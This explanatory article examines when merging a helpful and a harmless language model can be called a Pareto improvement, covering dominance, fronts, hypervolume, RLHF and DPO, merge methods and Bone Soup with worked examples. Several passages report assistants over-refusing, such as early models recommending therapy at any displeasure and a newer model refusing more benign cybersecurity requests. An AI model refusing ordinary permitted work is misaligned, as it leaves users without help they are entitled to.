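# When a merged language model can claim a Pareto improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness

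## What does a Pareto front mean for a model that should be helpful and harmless?

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks, the numbers that determine how each network behaves, into one network of the same size. Developers of language models commonly average the weights of a model trained to be helpful and a model trained to be harmless, hoping to get a single assistant with most of both qualities. They may then call the result a Pareto improvement or place it on the Pareto front. Both terms come from the study of decisions with several goals and are named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. They have exact definitions, so a claim that uses them needs evidence that the merged model meets those definitions.

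### Two objectives that conflict

Helpfulness means doing what a user asks, and doing it well. Harmlessness means not hurting the user and not assisting anyone who wants to hurt others. An assistant that refuses every request is harmless but useless, while one that answers every request is as useful as its skill allows, including to people who want to do harm. Most requests raise no conflict, since a model can fully answer a question about a recipe or taxes without risk. The two goals conflict when a user asks something like which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, because the user might be a worried parent or someone with worse intentions. A model that refuses more of these requests becomes more harmless and less helpful.

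Helpfulness and harmlessness have been separate training targets since 2022, when researchers at the AI developer Anthropic collected a dataset for each. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which let the researchers identify the model's weaknesses.

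The researchers then trained preference models, networks that predict which of two responses a person would choose, on sets of 42,000 comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, meaning it tended to favor the response people had rejected. Bai and colleagues described helpfulness and harmlessness as "partially anti-correlated objectives". The same conflict appeared in conversation, where many of their early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They suggested that this happened because a flat refusal scores very well on harmlessness and is easy to learn, while being helpful takes skill.

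In *Constitutional AI*, a second Anthropic paper from the same year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) treated the conflict as something that better training could reduce. They trained assistants on feedback from an AI model that applied a short list of written principles, and plotted each model's helpfulness against its harmlessness. The assistants trained on human feedback traded one quality for the other, while the new ones were less harmful at the same level of helpfulness. Raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the shape of the trade-off depends partly on what they count as good behaviour.

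Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict in current models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the classifiers that guard the model against cyber misuse, knowing that they would block some benign uses.

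### Dominance, Pareto improvement and the front

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model. Each model then has a pair of scores,

f(θ) = (h(θ), s(θ)),

where h is helpfulness, s is harmlessness, and higher is better for both. In practice developers use measurable stand-ins. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic reported two rates side by side: how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests, and how often it refused benign ones. (The second rate has to change sign before it can serve as h, and rates of refusal are imperfect measures of either quality.)

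Model A dominates model B if h(A) ≥ h(B) and s(A) ≥ s(B), and at least one inequality is strict. A Pareto improvement is a change from a named model to one that dominates it. The Pareto front of a set of models contains the members that no other member dominates. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the same definitions with the inequalities reversed, because the field usually minimises its objectives.

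Five invented models, scored from 0 to 100, show how this works.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | none |
| B | 30 | 90 | none |
| C | 55 | 55 | none |
| D | 50 | 55 | C |
| E | 20 | 85 | B |

With two objectives, you can find the front quickly by sorting the models from most to least helpful and keeping each one only if it scores higher on harmlessness than every model above it. A stays because it comes first, and C stays because its harmlessness score of 55 is higher than A's 30. D is dropped because it only ties with C on harmlessness and is less helpful. B stays with a score of 90, and E is dropped because it doesn't score higher than B. The front is A, C and B.

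None of those three dominates another. To choose between them, someone has to decide how many points of harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth, which the definition of dominance doesn't specify. Likewise, neither Sonnet 5 nor Sonnet 4.6 dominates the other on the Claude Code tests, because each does better on one of the two rates.

Suppose that A is the helpful parent, B is the harmless parent, C is their merge and D is the assistant that the developer ships today. C is a Pareto improvement on D, but not on A or B. Compared with A, for example, C scores 35 points lower on helpfulness and 25 points higher on harmlessness. A claim of Pareto improvement is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which model the merge improves on.

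### Observed, family and global fronts

A front belongs to a set of models, and for merged models there are three sets that a reader could have in mind.

The observed front contains the tested models that no other tested model dominates. In the example it is A, B and C.

The family front contains the best trade-offs that models in one merge family can achieve. For a linear average of A and B, the family is every model of the form (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with the merge weight t from 0 to 1. If C is the merge at t = 0.5, an untested merge at t = 0.4 might score (62, 56), which would dominate C.

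The global front contains the best trade-offs that any model could reach under stated limits on architecture, data and compute. A model trained from the start on both kinds of data might score (75, 75) and dominate every merge mentioned so far. The definition has to include the limits because the trade-off changes with them. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 in training preference models, the smallest model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest (52 billion) lost 1.5%.

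Each wider set contains the narrower one, so a tested merge on the global front is also on the family front and the observed front, but the reverse does not follow. It is also very easy for a model to be on an observed front, because every finite, non-empty set of models has at least one non-dominated member. A model with the highest total of the two scores is always non-dominated, since any model that dominated it would have a higher total. Emmerich and Deutz state that a non-dominated member exists for any number of objectives.

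A developer who runs a sweep, testing merges at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 1, will therefore always find at least one merge or parent on the observed front, even if all of them are poor. If every score in the table were divided by ten, the same three models would make up the front. Finding a non-dominated merge among those tested proves nothing about the global front.

### Weighted sums and dented fronts

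The usual way to turn two objectives into one is to add them with weights. Choose a number w between 0 and 1 and look for the model that maximises

w·h(θ) + (1 − w)·s(θ).

This w is an objective weight, which sets how much each quality matters. It differs from the merge weight t, which mixes the parameters of two parent models, and from the model's own weights θ.

If w lies strictly between 0 and 1, the model with the largest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front of the models searched, since any model that dominated it would have a larger sum. This is not guaranteed at w = 0 or w = 1. With all the weight on harmlessness, model B at (30, 90) ties with an assistant at (0, 90) that refuses everything, so the search could pick that assistant even though B dominates it. Emmerich and Deutz state the guarantee for zero weights as well, but their proof needs every weight to be positive.

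A weighted sum can also miss parts of the front altogether. Take A, B and C again:

- A, at (90, 30), has the weighted sum 30 + 60w.
- B, at (30, 90), has the weighted sum 90 − 60w.
- C, at (55, 55), has the weighted sum 55 for every w.

At w = 0.5, A and B both reach 60, and moving w in either direction raises one of them. The better of A and B therefore always has at least 60, while C never has more than 55, so no choice of w selects C, even though nothing in the set dominates it. On a graph, C sits below the straight line from A to B, in a dent in the front. If C had scored (65, 65), above the line, it would have won for every w between about 0.42 and 0.58.

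Other ways of combining the objectives can select a model in a dent. One is to choose the most helpful model with harmlessness of at least 50. This selects C, because A is not harmless enough and B is less helpful than C. Another, Chebyshev scalarisation, chooses the model whose largest shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal point of (90, 90) and equal weights, this also selects C, which falls short by 35 on both objectives, while A and B each fall short by 60 on one.

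A merge weight applies to parameters, so the merged model need not maximise any weighted sum of scores. It can lie in a dent in the front or be dominated by another model. Even if training on weighted sums works perfectly, the resulting comparison models cannot show that the front has no other members in the gaps between them.

### Hypervolume

To compare whole sets of models, researchers often reduce each set to one number, the hypervolume. They choose a reference point that is worse than every model on both objectives. Each model then dominates a rectangle whose opposite corners are the reference point and the model's scores. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, or the volume when there are three objectives.

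With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers 90 × 30 = 2,700 and B covers 30 × 90 = 2,700. Their rectangles overlap in a square of 30 × 30 = 900, so the hypervolume of A and B together is 4,500. C adds a square of 25 × 25 = 625, for a total of 5,125, so a model in a dent in the front can still increase the hypervolume. Adding D changes nothing, because C's rectangle already contains D's.

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, trace the measure's popularity to strict monotonicity, which means that a set of solutions that dominates another has a larger hypervolume. The converse does not hold. A and B together have a larger hypervolume than C alone (4,500 against 3,025), but neither dominates C. A higher hypervolume therefore does not prove a Pareto improvement over any particular model.

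The number, and sometimes the ranking, also depends on the reference point. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example with two sets, on objectives to be minimised. The first set scores higher, 44 to 40, when the reference point is (11, 9), but lower, 48 to 49, when it is (10, 11).

### How developers train the parents

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen collection, such as good answers to questions. Teaching a model to be helpful or harmless usually takes a further step that uses comparisons between answers, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

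In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect such comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a network that gives any answer a number, r, chosen so that differences in r match people's choices:

probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, and charge it for drifting away from the model it started as:

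maximise: average reward − β × KL(model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it learned from, and without a penalty the language model can collapse into repeating a single high-scoring answer. The penalty's effect varies in practice. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their 2022 assistants and thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

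Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Their starting point is that the penalised problem has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this turns any trained model into a reward,

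r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for r in the formula for people's choices and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, likens the procedure to ordinary supervised learning. The penalty for drift remains because the old probabilities are still in the formula, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

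Either method can produce the two parents, one from helpfulness comparisons and the other from harmlessness comparisons. The main alternative to merging them is multi-objective training, which trains one model on a weighted sum of the two rewards, w × r(helpful) + (1 − w) × r(harmless). A developer who wants five different balances usually needs five training runs. Merging needs two runs, after which each further balance takes some arithmetic and a round of testing.

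### How developers merge them

Ordinary merging requires parent models with the same architecture, and it works best when both come from the same starting model, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys the methods, four of which are in common use.

Linear averaging computes each merged weight as (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) moves from one parent to the other along an arc, because a straight line between two vectors pointing in different directions cuts inside the arc and shrinks the weights. SLERP keeps the length of the weight vector constant only if the parents' vectors have the same length.

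TIES and DARE work on task vectors, the differences between each fine-tuned parent and the shared starting model. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, chooses a positive or negative direction for each parameter, and averages the changes that agree with it. The direction is the sign of the summed changes, so one change of +0.5 outweighs two of −0.2, and with two parents the larger change sets the direction. DARE deletes a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which preserves their expected total. If it deletes 90% of the changes, it multiplies the rest by ten. Developers then combine the resulting task vectors by another method, such as addition or TIES.

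Each of these operators generates its own merge family, with its own family front. A developer who has mapped the front for linear averages of A and B still does not know where the TIES merges of the same parents lie.

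## Why might averaging two models' weights give good trade-offs?

Averaging the weights of two good models often produces another good model if both were fine-tuned from the same starting model. This isn't obvious in advance, because a network's output depends non-linearly on its weights, and averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually works badly. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) used this finding to propose averaging as a substitute for multi-objective training that takes less compute, and the argument that merging can reach the best trade-offs between rewards originated there. The paper's main language model, LLaMA-7B, is several generations old, so its scores are more dated than its reasoning.

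### One training run per reward

The method has four steps:

1. Choose one starting model. Rame and colleagues took a LLaMA-7B that had already learned to follow instructions.
2. Make a copy for each reward, and train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward, with every other setting the same.
3. Average the weights of the trained copies, (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, at several merge weights t between 0 and 1. With more than two parents, the coefficients still have to be non-negative and add up to one.
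4. Score the merges on validation data, which played no part in training, and keep the one that best fits the user's preferences.

The chosen merge then answers users on its own and takes no more compute to run than one parent. The name "rewarded soups" comes from "model soups", the earlier practice of averaging models trained for the same objective under different settings. Merging models trained on the same reward can't replace merging models trained on different ones. When Rame and colleagues interpolated between two image-captioning models trained on the same reward, they covered only a small part of the Pareto front.

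### Two hypotheses, one much stronger

The paper states two working hypotheses. The connectivity hypothesis says that a merge does at least as well on every reward as the same average of its parents' scores:

R((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) ≥ (1 − t)R(θ_A) + tR(θ_B), for each reward R and every t from 0 to 1.

If the helpful parent A scores 90 on helpfulness and 30 on harmlessness, and the harmless parent B scores 30 on helpfulness and 90 on harmlessness, their halfway merge has to score at least 60 on both objectives. A random mixture of the two would average 60 on each.

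The coverage hypothesis is that, for every pair of scores on the Pareto front, some merge has those scores. If this is true, anyone who ranks models by a weighted sum of the two rewards can find a best possible model among the merges, because the front always contains one.

Connectivity doesn't imply coverage, because connectivity compares a merge only with its own parents. Suppose the halfway merge scores (65, 65). That exceeds the threshold of 60, but if training on both rewards together could produce a model at (75, 75), the merge is not on the Pareto front. A developer can check connectivity at any chosen merge weight by scoring the merge and its two parents, but coverage depends on how merges compare with every other model the developer could have trained.

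### Why the average works at all

Linear mode connectivity makes averaging possible. Two trained networks have this property when the error does not rise along the straight line from one network's weights to the other's. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured it on image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of a network, trained each on the same data in a different random order, and tested 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the trained weights. They defined the error barrier as the highest error along the line minus the mean error of the two endpoints.

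When they made the copies before any training, the barrier was so high for all but the smallest network that some averages did no better than random guessing. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier for ResNet-20, a small classifier, while the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%.

Language models that start from the same pretrained weights share a very long period of training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, a 2020 study of image models, reports that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed close together in one basin, a connected region of low loss, and made similar mistakes. Networks trained from random weights ended up in different basins.

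Song and Zheng attribute part of the difference to the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Shuffling the units in a layer, along with their connections, produces a network that behaves identically but has very different weights. Averaging the original with the shuffled copy mixes units that have unrelated roles. Fine-tuning both models from the same starting weights avoids this because each unit largely keeps its original role.

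Distance matters too. For a loss whose curvature never exceeds K, the survey gives the bound

loss(halfway merge) ≤ average loss of the parents + (K/8) × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖².

Halving the distance between the parents therefore cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. The distances are often small. In *MAP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one pretrained image model for eight tasks and found that the changes added up to between 1.1% and 1.7% of the total size of the original weights. Longer training could push parents further apart, but when Rame and colleagues doubled the training steps in a summarisation task and a captioning task, the merges still worked well.

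Some definitions of linear mode connectivity are too weak to support a claim about trade-offs. Song and Zheng's definition allows the loss along the line between two models to rise as high as the worse parent's. This is a sensible test for two models trained on the same task, but a merge of A and B at (30, 30) would pass it on both objectives, even though both parents dominate it. The connectivity hypothesis would require (60, 60) at the midpoint. In *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) note that models fine-tuned from one starting point are usually connected, but they describe the results of simple averaging as generally unsatisfactory, especially when the tasks interfere with each other.

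### When the line of merges is exactly the front

There is one case in which merging provably gives the best trade-offs. Close to its peak, a smooth score looks like an upside-down bowl, which a quadratic formula describes. Suppose that each parent sits exactly at the peak of its own score, and that the two bowls have the same shape:

h(θ) = 90 − ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A)

s(θ) = 90 − ½(θ − θ_B)ᵀH(θ − θ_B)

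The matrix H holds the curvature, meaning how quickly a score falls in each direction away from its peak. Now find the model that maximises the weighted sum w·h + (1 − w)·s. At the maximum the slope is zero:

−wH(θ − θ_A) − (1 − w)H(θ − θ_B) = 0.

Since the scores fall in every direction, H has an inverse and drops out of the equation, which leaves

θ = wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B.

The best model for any objective weight w is thus a weighted average of the parents, with merge weight t = 1 − w.

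A geometric argument shows that the front contains only merges of A and B. Each score depends only on the distance to one parent, measured using H. Moving any model that is off the straight line through the parents to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both parents, which raises both scores. If that point lies beyond one of the parents, moving the model back to that parent raises both scores again. Every model outside the segment between A and B is therefore dominated. Along the segment, getting closer to one parent means moving away from the other, so no merge dominates another. The merges therefore make up the whole front, and the coverage hypothesis holds exactly.

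With the example's numbers, the merges score h = 90 − 60t² and s = 90 − 60(1 − t)². The halfway merge reaches (75, 75), well above the 60 that connectivity requires. At t = 0.2 the scores are 87.6 and 51.6, so harmlessness rises by 21.6 points while helpfulness falls by 2.4. The trade-off is this favourable because each score is almost flat near its peak, so the first steps away from a parent lower the score on that parent's objective very little. Even here no merge is a Pareto improvement on either parent, since each parent has the best possible score on its own objective.

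The bowls can also differ in overall steepness. If harmlessness falls off three times as fast as helpfulness in every direction, the merges still make up the front, but a user who cares equally about both objectives should choose t = 0.75 instead of 0.5. Even in the most favourable case, therefore, a merge weight does not measure how much each objective matters.

Rame and colleagues prove a more general bound for two rewards. They still assume that both are quadratic and that each parent is at the peak of its own reward. The curvatures may now differ from direction to direction, as long as the two bowls share the same axes. Let M be the largest ratio between the two curvatures along any axis, and suppose that each parent falls short of the other by the same amount, Δ, on the other's reward. The best merge then misses the highest possible weighted sum by at most

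Δ × w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² / (w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M).

When the curvatures are identical, M = 1 and the bound is zero. In the example, Δ is 60, so with equal objective weights the merge could fall short of the best model by up to 1.7 points when M = 2 and up to about 10 points when M = 10. This is because a merge applies one coefficient to all parameters, while the best model may need a different coefficient along each axis.

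Changing M changes the best available alternative but not the merges' scores, so the halfway merge stays at (75, 75). All of these bowls satisfy the connectivity hypothesis, so a developer could confirm the hypothesis at every merge weight and learn nothing about whether a better model exists.

Experiments on image classification and captioning give reasonable support for modelling scores as quadratic bowls. Li and colleagues fitted quadratic surfaces to the scores of merged image classifiers, and the fits explained about 95% of the variation for merges of two tasks, 98% for three and 87% for eight. In a captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, one reward changed quadratically with the merge weight and the other linearly. However, a good fit to each score does not show whether two bowls have the same shape, and neither set of results measured helpfulness or harmlessness.

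### Averaging weights as a way of averaging predictions

Another argument for merging makes no assumption about bowls. It starts from the exact solution that DPO also relies on, in which exp(r/β) multiplies each answer's old probability. If r is a weighted sum of two rewards, the exponential splits into two factors, one for each parent, and the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to

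(helpful parent's probability)^w × (harmless parent's probability)^(1 − w).

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) works out the best compromise between any number of rewards, which in practice means averaging the parents' log-probabilities. Suppose the only possible answers to a prompt are a full reply and a refusal. The helpful parent gives the full reply odds of 9 to 1, and the harmless parent gives it odds of 1 to 4. With equal weights, the best compromise gives it odds of √(9 × ¼) = 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

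Rame and colleagues show that averaging two parent models' weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their predictions when the parents are close. If you approximate each parent's output linearly around the merge, the linear terms cancel, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the distance between the parents. A merge of two close parents should therefore approximate the best model for a weighted sum of their rewards.

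This argument has several gaps. It assumes that both parents reached the optimum under the same β. The formula is exact for whole answers, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The optimum also balances reward against drift, so it need not have the best helpfulness and harmlessness scores. In the captioning experiments, averaging predictions beat averaging weights, but it requires running both networks for every input.

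### Merging against multi-objective training

Testing the coverage hypothesis directly would require knowing the Pareto front, which Rame and colleagues acknowledge is unknown. Better data, a better starting model or a different training algorithm could raise every score, so they define the front relative to a training procedure. It is global only in the sense that it covers all the weights fine-tuning could reach within that shared procedure. They estimated it by multi-objective training with everything else held constant.

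In the summarisation experiments, one reward model scored summaries for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the facts. The researchers compared the resulting fronts by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point. A smaller area is better, whereas hypervolume as usually defined is better when higher.

| Task | Merging | Multi-objective training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
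| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Merging left an area about 8% larger than the multi-objective runs did on news and less than 1% smaller on Reddit posts, where a smaller area is better. That is a good result for two training runs. No set of models can beat the true front, so if merging's small lead on Reddit is real, the multi-objective runs used as the yardstick had not traced the whole front either. The researchers suspect that averaging sometimes wins because it smooths out random variation between training runs.

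Their other experiments suggest that merging works best when the rewards largely agree. With two reward models for the beauty of generated images, merging gave a better front than multi-objective training. Some merged models outscored one parent on both rewards, including the one that parent was trained on. When the researchers added a detector of unsafe images, whose scores tended to rise as image quality fell, multi-objective training did better. They concede that merging is likely to do worse on fully opposed rewards, which drive the parents further apart and make their curvatures less alike. In captioning, adding a multi-objective model to the mix improved the merged front, which they took as a sign that coverage does not strictly hold.

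These results call for some caution because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The paper's assistant experiments used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but they do not settle the question. All four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in architecture and training. A merge that scores well on all four has therefore done well on several measures of roughly the same quality.

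*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) comes closer to testing the real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, and tests how closely other methods can match a model trained directly at a chosen objective weight. Merging existing models came closest on the two scores combined, ahead of picking one of them. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, however, the merges fell well short of the directly trained model's reward. The paper calls merging "an interpolation heuristic, not an optimization procedure". Each model came from a single training run, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

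### How predictably merged models behave

Recent experiments, mostly on objectives other than helpfulness and harmlessness, show that behaviour often changes smoothly as the weights move from one parent model's to the other's, though it sometimes changes abruptly. Averaging would be of little use if behaviour changed erratically between the parents.

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained pairs of Llama 2 models at opposite extremes of five style attributes, such as formal and informal. Scores for politeness, formality and simplicity rose in a nearly straight line with the merge weight, while sentiment and humour levelled off near the extremes. Merges that went far beyond either parent, at weights below about −1 or above 2, became unpredictable. A straight line only just satisfies the connectivity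 hypothesis, so this smooth control is not evidence of an unusually good trade-off.

A merged model's accuracy can be higher than a straight line between the two original models' accuracies would predict. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merged the released weights of a model that makes classification-style decisions, which had 72.9% accuracy, with a fine-tuned version that had 92.6%. The halfway merge scored 6.9 points above the average of those two scores. On a multilingual test, it reached 71.7%, compared with 61.2% and 73.6% for the two original models. But one of these models was trained from the other, so this merge did not require a compromise between two specialized models.

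Two papers have interpolated between an "Instruct" model, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" model, which reasons at length first. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) reports steady, predictable changes. Its merges were more accurate than the Instruct parent and used fewer tokens than the Thinking parent, which would be true of any reasonable compromise between the two. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports much less steady changes between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The table gives their average scores on instruction-following (IFEval), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The numbers in brackets are the straight-line averages, which are the minimum scores expected under the connectivity hypothesis.

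| Weight on Thinking | IFEval | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 83.5 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| 0.2 | 79.7 (84.1) | 52.2 (53.4) | 48.9 (46.2) |
| 0.4 | 70.2 (84.7) | 55.8 (60.1) | 61.3 (51.1) |
| 0.5 | 68.8 (85.1) | 62.5 (63.5) | 64.5 (53.6) |
| 0.6 | 85.9 (85.4) | 71.0 (66.9) | 66.2 (56.0) |
| 0.8 | 86.9 (86.0) | 80.5 (73.6) | 66.2 (60.9) |
| 1 (Thinking) | 86.6 | 80.4 | 65.8 |

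On the science questions, every merge beat the straight line between the two parents' scores. On instruction-following, the halfway merge scored about 15 points below the worse parent. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to answer length. At low merge weights, the model writes far longer answers without yet adopting the Thinking model's separate reasoning phase, and some of the test's instructions limit answer length. Changing the sampling settings at a merge weight of 0.4 moved the score by less than two points, so those settings don't explain the drop.

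The parents' weights were also the most similar of any pair among the Qwen3-4B variants the researchers compared. Similarity makes a merge more likely to work, but it doesn't guarantee connectivity on a particular score.

In the same sweep, the merge with 80% of the weight on Thinking was a Pareto improvement over the Thinking parent. It matched or beat that parent on all three average scores and used fewer tokens on every test, including 23% fewer on the mathematics problems. All three gains in accuracy are under half a point, so the shorter answers are stronger evidence of an improvement.

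### The saving in training runs

The most practical argument for merging is that it takes fewer training runs, and the saving grows with the number of rewards. With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible balances. Multi-objective training would need a separate run for each, while merging needs three runs in total. The parent models can be trained on separate machines without exchanging data, and a user can choose the balance afterwards.

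Rame and colleagues measured the advantage of merging by averaging results over all possible preferences between two rewards. They compared merging, with two training runs and a choice of 11 merge weights, to multi-objective training with a growing number of runs at different objective weights. Multi-objective training needed many more than two runs to match merging.

Li and colleagues also reduced the number of merges that need testing. They fitted quadratics to the scores of 30 merges of two image classifiers and found a Pareto front about as good as the one from a direct search over 200 merges.

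The comparison with repeated training is less decisive now that developers can train one model that takes the desired balance as an input. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) tests such a method, LambdaMix, on PKU-SafeRLHF with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. At one setting, LambdaMix scored 5.501 on helpfulness and 8.622 on harmlessness. No competing method, merges included, scored above 5.439 on helpfulness or 8.488 on harmlessness at any setting, so this one LambdaMix setting beat them all on both measures. Merging still has the clearer cost advantage when the parent models already exist, or when their owners cannot pool the training data, as with hospital records.

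## When do merged models fall short of the best possible trade-off?

A merge can satisfy the connectivity hypothesis at every merge weight and still score lower than another model on both objectives. This happens when the two scores fall at different relative rates in different directions in parameter space, which an example with only two parameters can show.

### A merge that another model dominates

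Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give two rewards for a model whose only parameters are x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Treat r₁ as helpfulness and r₂ as harmlessness. Zero is the best possible score on each. The helpful parent sits at (1, 1) and scores (0, −20), while the harmless parent sits at (3, −1) and scores (−8, 0). Their equal merge is the model at (2, 0), with scores

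r₁ = −1 − 1 = −2 and r₂ = −1 − 4 = −5.

The average of the parents' scores is (−4, −10), so the merge easily passes the connectivity test. But a model at (1.611, −0.275) scores about (−2.00, −4.03) and dominates the merge, since its r₁ before rounding is just above −2.

Testing more merge weights cannot close this gap. Every merge of the two parents has the form (1 + 2t, 1 − 2t), which gives

r₁ = −8t² and r₂ = −20(1 − t)².

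A merge does at least as well as the equal merge on r₁ only if t is 0.5 or less, and on r₂ only if t is 0.5 or more. Only the equal merge meets both conditions, so it is on the family front, and a sweep in steps of 0.001 would find nothing better. The other merges have the same problem, as the table shows.

| Merge weight t | r₁ of the merge | r₂ of the merge | Best possible r₂ at the same r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
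| 0.25 | −0.5 | −11.25 | −10.22 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −5 | −4.03 |
| 0.75 | −4.5 | −1.25 | −0.89 |

Only the two parents are on the global front. Every merge between them is on the family front and off the global one.

### Why unequal curvature causes the shortfall

For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the best model is at (2, −0.6). It lies halfway from the helpful parent to the harmless one in x, but 80% of the way in y, because r₂ is four times as steep as r₁ in the y direction. Moving y towards the harmless parent therefore raises r₂ by more than it lowers r₁. A merge applies one coefficient to both parameters, so it can't combine 50% of the helpful parent's x with 20% of its y.

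The best model lies off the line because the ratio of the two curvatures differs between x and y. If the ratio were the same for both, a difference in overall steepness would only change which merge suits the user best.

You can also see the problem by changing a merge slightly. Lowering x by 0.4 and y by 0.2 takes the merge at (2, 0) to a model at (1.6, −0.2), which scores (−1.80, −4.52), better on both. Lowering x raises r₁ by more than lowering y reduces it, and lowering y raises r₂ by more than lowering x reduces it. A small enough step in the same direction improves every merge strictly between the parents on both rewards.

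A language model has billions of parameters, and the ratio between the two curvatures need not be the same in every direction, so merged models normally fall short of the best possible trade-off. The size of the shortfall depends on the models and can't be determined from the merged models' scores alone.

### Training the parents on mixed rewards

The best models in the example lie on a curve that runs from one parent to the other and bends away from the straight line. Two points partway along that curve have a straight line between them that stays much closer to it. Xie and colleagues use this fact. Their method, Bone Soup, trains each parent on a mixture of the rewards that leans towards one of them:

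h₁ = βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ and h₂ = (1 − β)r₁ + βr₂, with β between 0.5 and 1.

(This β is unrelated to the one that penalises drift.) Ordinary merging is the case β = 1.

In the worked example, β is 0.6, which puts the new parents at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Merging them equally gives a model close to (2, −0.58). Its average reward is −2.60, which matches the best possible average to two decimal places, while the ordinary merge averages −3.5. However, the new merge is not a Pareto improvement on the ordinary one, because r₁ falls from −2 to about −3.51 while r₂ rises from −5 to about −1.69.

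Some merges of mixed-reward parents dominate the ordinary merge. With β = 0.8, the parents are at (1.4, 0) and about (2.6, −0.88). A merge of 80% of the first and 20% of the second scores about (−1.79, −4.56), while the ordinary merge scores (−2, −5).

The merge weights need adjusting too, because each parent was already trained on a mix of both rewards. If a user gives r₁ a weight of w, Bone Soup gives the parent trained mostly on r₁ a merge weight of (w + β − 1)/(2β − 1). At β = 0.8 and w = 0.5, that weight is 0.5, but at w = 1 it is about 1.33, and the other parent gets −0.33. In three question-answering comparisons, using w directly as the merge weight gave a worse front than ordinary merging in one and a slightly better front in the other two. Full Bone Soup did better in all three.

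Xie and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's conversation data. They tested summaries on the same model and question answering on the smaller T5-large. The table gives the hypervolume for each pair of objectives. The scales differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Objectives | Ordinary merging | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
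| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Summaries: faithful and preferred | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Answers: factual and relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 |
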